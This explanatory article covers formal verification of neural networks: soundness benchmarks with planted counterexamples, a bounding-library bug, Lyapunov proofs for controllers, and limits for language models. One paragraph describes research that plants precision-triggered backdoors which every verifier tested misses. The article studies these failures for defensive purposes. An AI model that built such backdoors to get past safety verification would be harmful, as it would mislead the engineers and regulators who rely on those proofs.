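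In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed a better test. Zhang is a co-author, as are several past contributors to alpha-beta-CROWN. They trained networks to misclassify, by a small margin, a chosen point near the edge of the input box, while also training them to resist repeated attacks at other points in the box. Ordinary attacks rarely find the resulting counterexample, but because it is known to exist, any verifier that reports a proof must be wrong.

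They made 26 small networks this way and kept 206 counterexamples that even strong attacks had missed, including attacks with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each. In one network, the input box extended 0.5 in each direction, but changing a hidden counterexample's inputs by only 0.00026 on average was enough for the network to classify it correctly. The benchmark also includes ordinary instances without planted counterexamples, so a developer can't assume that every proof is false.

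Three of the four verifiers they tested produced false proofs:

- Alpha-beta-CROWN, in its 2024 competition version, failed on two networks with average-pooling layers. These contained ten hidden counterexamples, and the verifier reported false proofs for all ten when it split neurons and for seven when it split the input box.
- NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks.
- The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. The 2024 version reported none, but it no longer supported vision transformers.

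PyRAT, the fourth, reported no false proofs, though it didn't support vision transformers either.

The alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT failures came from the same bug in the auto_LiRPA library. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of each patch. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it computed wrong bounds, without warning, for networks that used a different step. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

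The mathematical proof that auto_LiRPA's bounds are valid doesn't rule out a coding error like this one. Agreement between verifiers can also be weak evidence that a result is correct when they share code, and alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both relied on auto_LiRPA.

A version of SoundnessBench has since become a competition benchmark, and alpha-beta-CROWN received its only 2026 penalty on it. The penalty was probably for a counterexample that the organisers' check rejected. A false proof is less likely because no other verifier settled that instance, so there was no valid counterexample that could have overruled a proof. Alpha-beta-CROWN's 45 accepted counterexamples on this benchmark are impressive, but its own team designed how the benchmark hides them.

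Another 2026 benchmark, SAT ReLU, is a more independent check. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, one of the organisers, built it by translating 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Half of the properties are true and half false, and alpha-beta-CROWN got all 100 right. SuperSimple, which uses the same bounding library, had 14 results counted as incorrect, all on false properties. The published totals don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so these errors may be unrelated to the library.

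### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Even a bug-free verifier can mislead its user because of the rounding in deployed networks. A short calculation shows how large the effect can be:

$$s = (2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}.$$

Suppose a network computes s = (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 and outputs 2s − 1. In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the output is 1. The common 32-bit floating-point format can't store 2^24 + 1, so a computer using it rounds that number to 2^24 and gets s = 0 and an output of −1. A proof that the output is always positive would be correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the deployed one. Subtracting 2^24 from itself before adding 1 gives the right answer even in 32 bits, but some systems change the order of operations from one run to the next.

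Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this weakness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks with hidden backdoors triggered by the precision or order of the calculations, so a network that behaves well in theory behaves badly on a particular system. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Their theoretical argument covers interval arithmetic and more advanced forms of bound propagation, the family of methods that includes CROWN.

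A verifier can round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that its own rounding never makes them too optimistic. But the bounds may still not hold for a deployed network that adds the same numbers in a different order. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. In the description of its 2026 entry, the alpha-beta-CROWN team lists support for 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but makes no comparable claim.

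In an honestly built network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so the main risk is to proofs with almost no margin. Users can reduce this risk by having the verifier prove that F(x) is greater than, say, 0.01 instead of 0. This doesn't help against a supplier who plants a backdoor, because the supplier can make rounding change the output by as much as they like. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, since its rounding errors can have a known limit that a proof can account for.

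Rounding also complicates how the contest checks counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers allowed counterexamples to break the problem's constraints slightly. One verifier could therefore correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run the network on that input, and if the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claimed proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its 10 points, but the organisers don't penalise others for claiming a proof. For example, if the property is F(x) > 0 and the organisers get an output of 0.00005, a verifier that reports the counterexample and one that claims a proof can both earn full points.

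### Proofs that others can check

The organisers eventually want to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues point to growing research on this, including work by NeuralSAT's developers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers. These methods therefore can't yet check most other tools.

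In principle, alpha-beta-CROWN's method seems well suited to checking. Finding good slopes and multipliers takes a long search, but the verifier could save the list of splits and the values it used for each case. A much simpler program could then recompute the bounds and confirm that the cases cover the whole region, without repeating the search. The program would also have to check the ranges of the hidden neurons, and the record could be enormous for a proof with a billion cases.

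A checker with its own code for each operation would probably have caught the average-pooling bug, but one that reused auto_LiRPA would have repeated it. Even an independent checker would confirm the result only for exact arithmetic, unless it also modeled the deployed system's rounding and order of operations.

ACT already uses a less demanding test. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the resulting values fall within the ranges the verifier computed. A value outside its range reveals a bug, but a finite set of samples can't show that the ranges are correct everywhere. ACT still had ten results counted as incorrect in 2026.

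## Larger networks, control systems and safety guarantees

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to 138 million. One might expect alpha-beta-CROWN to do worst on the largest networks, but the figures that Ladner and colleagues give for four image benchmarks don't follow that pattern:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
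|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN, image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet, an image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ViT, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The 18 properties for VGG16 allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 in 9 to 26 seconds each, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved the same 15. The other three took more than 1,000 seconds each, close to the average time limit of 1,200 seconds.

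Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in VGG16's first layer, because each of those neurons takes its input from a 3-by-3 patch of the image. The effect spreads in later layers, but many neurons' inputs still change too little to switch sign, so those neurons stay stable. The quick proofs are therefore weak evidence that the verifier could handle large changes to a whole photograph.

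The image generators are easier to verify because they have few inputs. Each takes a distance and four random numbers and produces the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. Halving the range of all five inputs splits the input region into only 32 smaller boxes, while doing the same for an image with 3,072 input values would give 2^3072.

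A proof about one of these generators shows only that the two networks agree. If the second network's estimates are wrong, the vehicle in the picture could still be at the wrong distance.

The vision transformers are small, but their architecture is harder to verify. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, relates the parts of its input to one another through a step called attention. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and uses exponentials and division to turn scores into weights. GenBaB can split such functions, but splitting never makes their relaxations exact.

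The alpha-beta-CROWN team designed this benchmark and simplified the networks, which have only two or three layers. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it is linear and needs no relaxation. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

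The verifier's 61.5% success rate on these transformers probably overstates how hard they are to verify, because the team had filtered out images that were easy to verify with simple bounds and limited each property to 100 seconds. The need to simplify the networks so heavily is better evidence of the difficulty.

### Training networks to be provable

Certified training adds a penalty for loose bounds, so that the trained network is easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and these alone would occupy one machine for almost 35 days.

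Four of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images. In the table, standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those correctly classified images for which the verifier also proved robustness. A change of 2/255 means each colour value may move by up to two of its 255 steps.

| Network | Permitted change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
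|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

For the first network, standard accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, of which 6.6 are timeouts and 10.9 are images with a counterexample. If the verifier eventually proved every timed-out image robust, certified accuracy would rise to 72.6%. For the wide version, the same calculation gives a range of 60.3% to 74.6% for certified accuracy. Because of the timeouts, these results don't show whether widening the network made it more or less robust.

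The networks tested at 8/255 had far fewer timeouts, even though the region around each image is much larger. Kaulen trained them for changes of that size, which seems to have made them easier to verify but less accurate. A low timeout rate is not much of an achievement by itself, since a network that gave every image the same label would be trivially robust. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, because better-trained networks have limited practical value if their guarantees can't be proved with a reasonable amount of computation.

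### Proving that a controller is stable

Control systems suit the verifier well because they often have few inputs. A controller repeatedly measures a system's state and computes an action. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the state is six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and three for how fast these change. An engineer wants to know from which states the controller will bring the drone back to a steady hover. Simulations can test only some starting states, each for a limited time.

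A Lyapunov function V makes it possible to answer this question without simulating any flights. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and must fall at every step, much as a ball rolling in a bowl with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom.

Suppose the state is a single number x with a target of 0, and the controller's action is u:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u.$$

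Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The controller applies u = −0.7x, limited to at most 0.2 in either direction. Two ReLU neurons are enough to represent this controller. From x = 0.9, the next state is 1.08 − 0.2 = 0.88, and V(x) = x² falls from 0.81 to 0.77. From x = 1.1, the next state is 1.12, and V rises. The controller is too weak to bring back any state beyond 1.

A check that V falls everywhere in the box from −1.5 to 1.5 would therefore fail, even though the controller works in much of it. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues avoid this by restricting the claim to states where V is below some threshold ρ. Write g(x) for the next state and κ for the fraction by which V must fall. The verifier then checks that every x in the box B satisfies

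$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \big(\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\,\big).$$

In the example, this holds with ρ = 0.81 and κ = 0.04. Any state with V below 0.81 moves to another state with V below 0.81, so the same condition applies at the next step. After 100 steps, V is below 2% of its starting value. A proof about a single step therefore covers every later step, for every starting state between −0.9 and 0.9.

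States very close to the target are hard to verify because V barely changes there, so even slightly loose bounds make the result inconclusive. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance or exclude a small zone around the target. With the zone excluded, the proof shows that the system enters the zone and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

The group's drone benchmark in the 2026 competition applies this method to a network with six inputs and only 275 parameters. Each of its 80 properties covers a ring of states on which V lies between two values. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 68 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 12, under time limits totaling about 36 minutes. Vibecheck matched this result, but no other verifier proved any of the properties.

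The 12 counterexamples show that this V fails to meet the condition at those states. They don't show that the drone would crash, and a different V might succeed. The rings are random, so the 68 proofs together don't necessarily provide a guarantee for one whole region.

### What a control proof assumes

Even a correct proof applies to the real system only if the equation for the system's motion is accurate enough. If the true growth factor in the example is 1.25 instead of 1.2, an error of about 4%, a state of 0.85 moves to 0.8625 and keeps drifting away, although the proof covered that state.

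In the drone benchmark, the equation of motion is a small neural network that the team trained to approximate the drone's dynamics. The proofs therefore hold for that network, and they apply to a real drone only if the approximation error is too small to matter.

Engineers can build in an allowance for error. Li and colleagues treat disturbances, such as gusts of wind, as additional inputs, so the box covers every combination of state and permitted disturbance. In the example, any state between −0.9 and 0.9 moves to within 0.88 of the target, so an extra push of less than 0.02 can't carry it out of the region. The guarantee is weaker, because the system stays in the region but may never reach the target. This allowance would not cover the wrong growth factor, which can add almost 0.045 per step. Engineers have to justify the size of the allowance with measurements of the real system.

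Researchers outside the group have also used the verifier for control. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who receives a finished controller from a vendor and can't retrain it. They look for a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Alpha-beta-CROWN can check whether a given box is such a set, but a highly nonlinear system rarely has a box-shaped one. They therefore train a second, invertible network that warps the state space until a box works, and then map the box back to the original states.

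Song and colleagues found proven sets for all 45 of their test systems with their new method and for none with their baseline. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because they adapted the baseline from a technique that trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together. The 45 successes are still good evidence that the verifier is useful on controllers its developers did not design.

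### How far this is from language models

Nothing comparable exists for large language models, partly because of their scale. They commonly have billions of parameters, and many properties remained unsettled even for the simplified vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000.

Text doesn't fit naturally into a box because there are no intermediate values between two words, as there are between two brightness levels. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces allows about 10^94 prompts of length 20, too many to check one by one. Researchers usually convert the text into lists of numbers called embeddings and draw a box around those.

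The safeNLP benchmark uses sentences from two collections, one about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries. Its designers generated rewordings that should keep the meaning, converted all the versions into embeddings with a language model, and drew the smallest box around the versions of each sentence. The property requires a classifier with about 4,000 parameters to label every point in the box correctly. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving the property for 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

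These proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the embeddings. The embedding of a new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence produces.

The hardest obstacle is probably defining the property to verify. For an aircraft network, a user can express "clear of conflict" as an inequality between output scores, but nobody has a formula for "harmful", which depends on what an answer means, who receives it and what they do with it. A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and verify the two together. As with the image generators, the proof would be only as reliable as the second network's scores.

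Zhang's group does not appear to have verified a language model that generates text. Zhang co-wrote *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), an early paper in this area, but its experiments tested models that classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative.

Another group, made up of Thanh Le and the NeuralSAT developers Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, released *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* in 2026. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a verifier uses to enclose possible values. The name suggests that ZonoGPT uses zonotopes, which represent how several values depend on the same unknowns. Suppose two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between −1 and 1. Separate ranges would allow their difference to be anything from −2 to 2, whereas a zonotope can represent that it is always 0. Tighter enclosures could help verifiers handle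 larger models, but they would not define harm.

### Verifying the network or verifying code

In the Schmidt Sciences interview, from the early years of the project, Zhang calls verification essential for aircraft and medical devices but "an overkill" for advertising and product recommendations. Zhang argues that such critical systems could not use AI at all without verification tools. This argument doesn't depend on language models, and the results on small controllers support its focus on critical systems.

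Zhang also says in the interview that the verifier can handle millions of neurons, up from a few hundred five years earlier. The VGG16 proofs support this for some properties, but the results depend heavily on the size of the region.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes avoiding the need to verify the most powerful neural networks by not deploying them. People would use these networks to discover algorithms, then have AI write the algorithms as ordinary software, with a proof that the software meets a human-written specification. A small program would check the proof. Tegmark reports success rates of 27%, 44% and 82% in the programming languages Lean, Rust and Dafny, respectively, and expected them to rise soon. At the time of the talk, Tegmark and collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal.

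The main attraction of this approach is that people would have to trust much less code. Tegmark says a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python, so the AI that wrote the code and the proof doesn't have to be reliable. A user of alpha-beta-CROWN has to trust the whole verifier, including its bounding library, where the average-pooling bug went unnoticed.

But some tasks may be impossible to specify precisely enough to rewrite as code. For example, no one can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code, but no one has shown this yet. Until then, a car or drone that relies on a camera will contain a neural network, and a proof about the surrounding code won't establish how that network responds to a slightly different image.

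Verified code would also need a specification, so it would not make "harmful" any easier to define. Proving that control software keeps a drone stable would still require an accurate model of how the drone moves.
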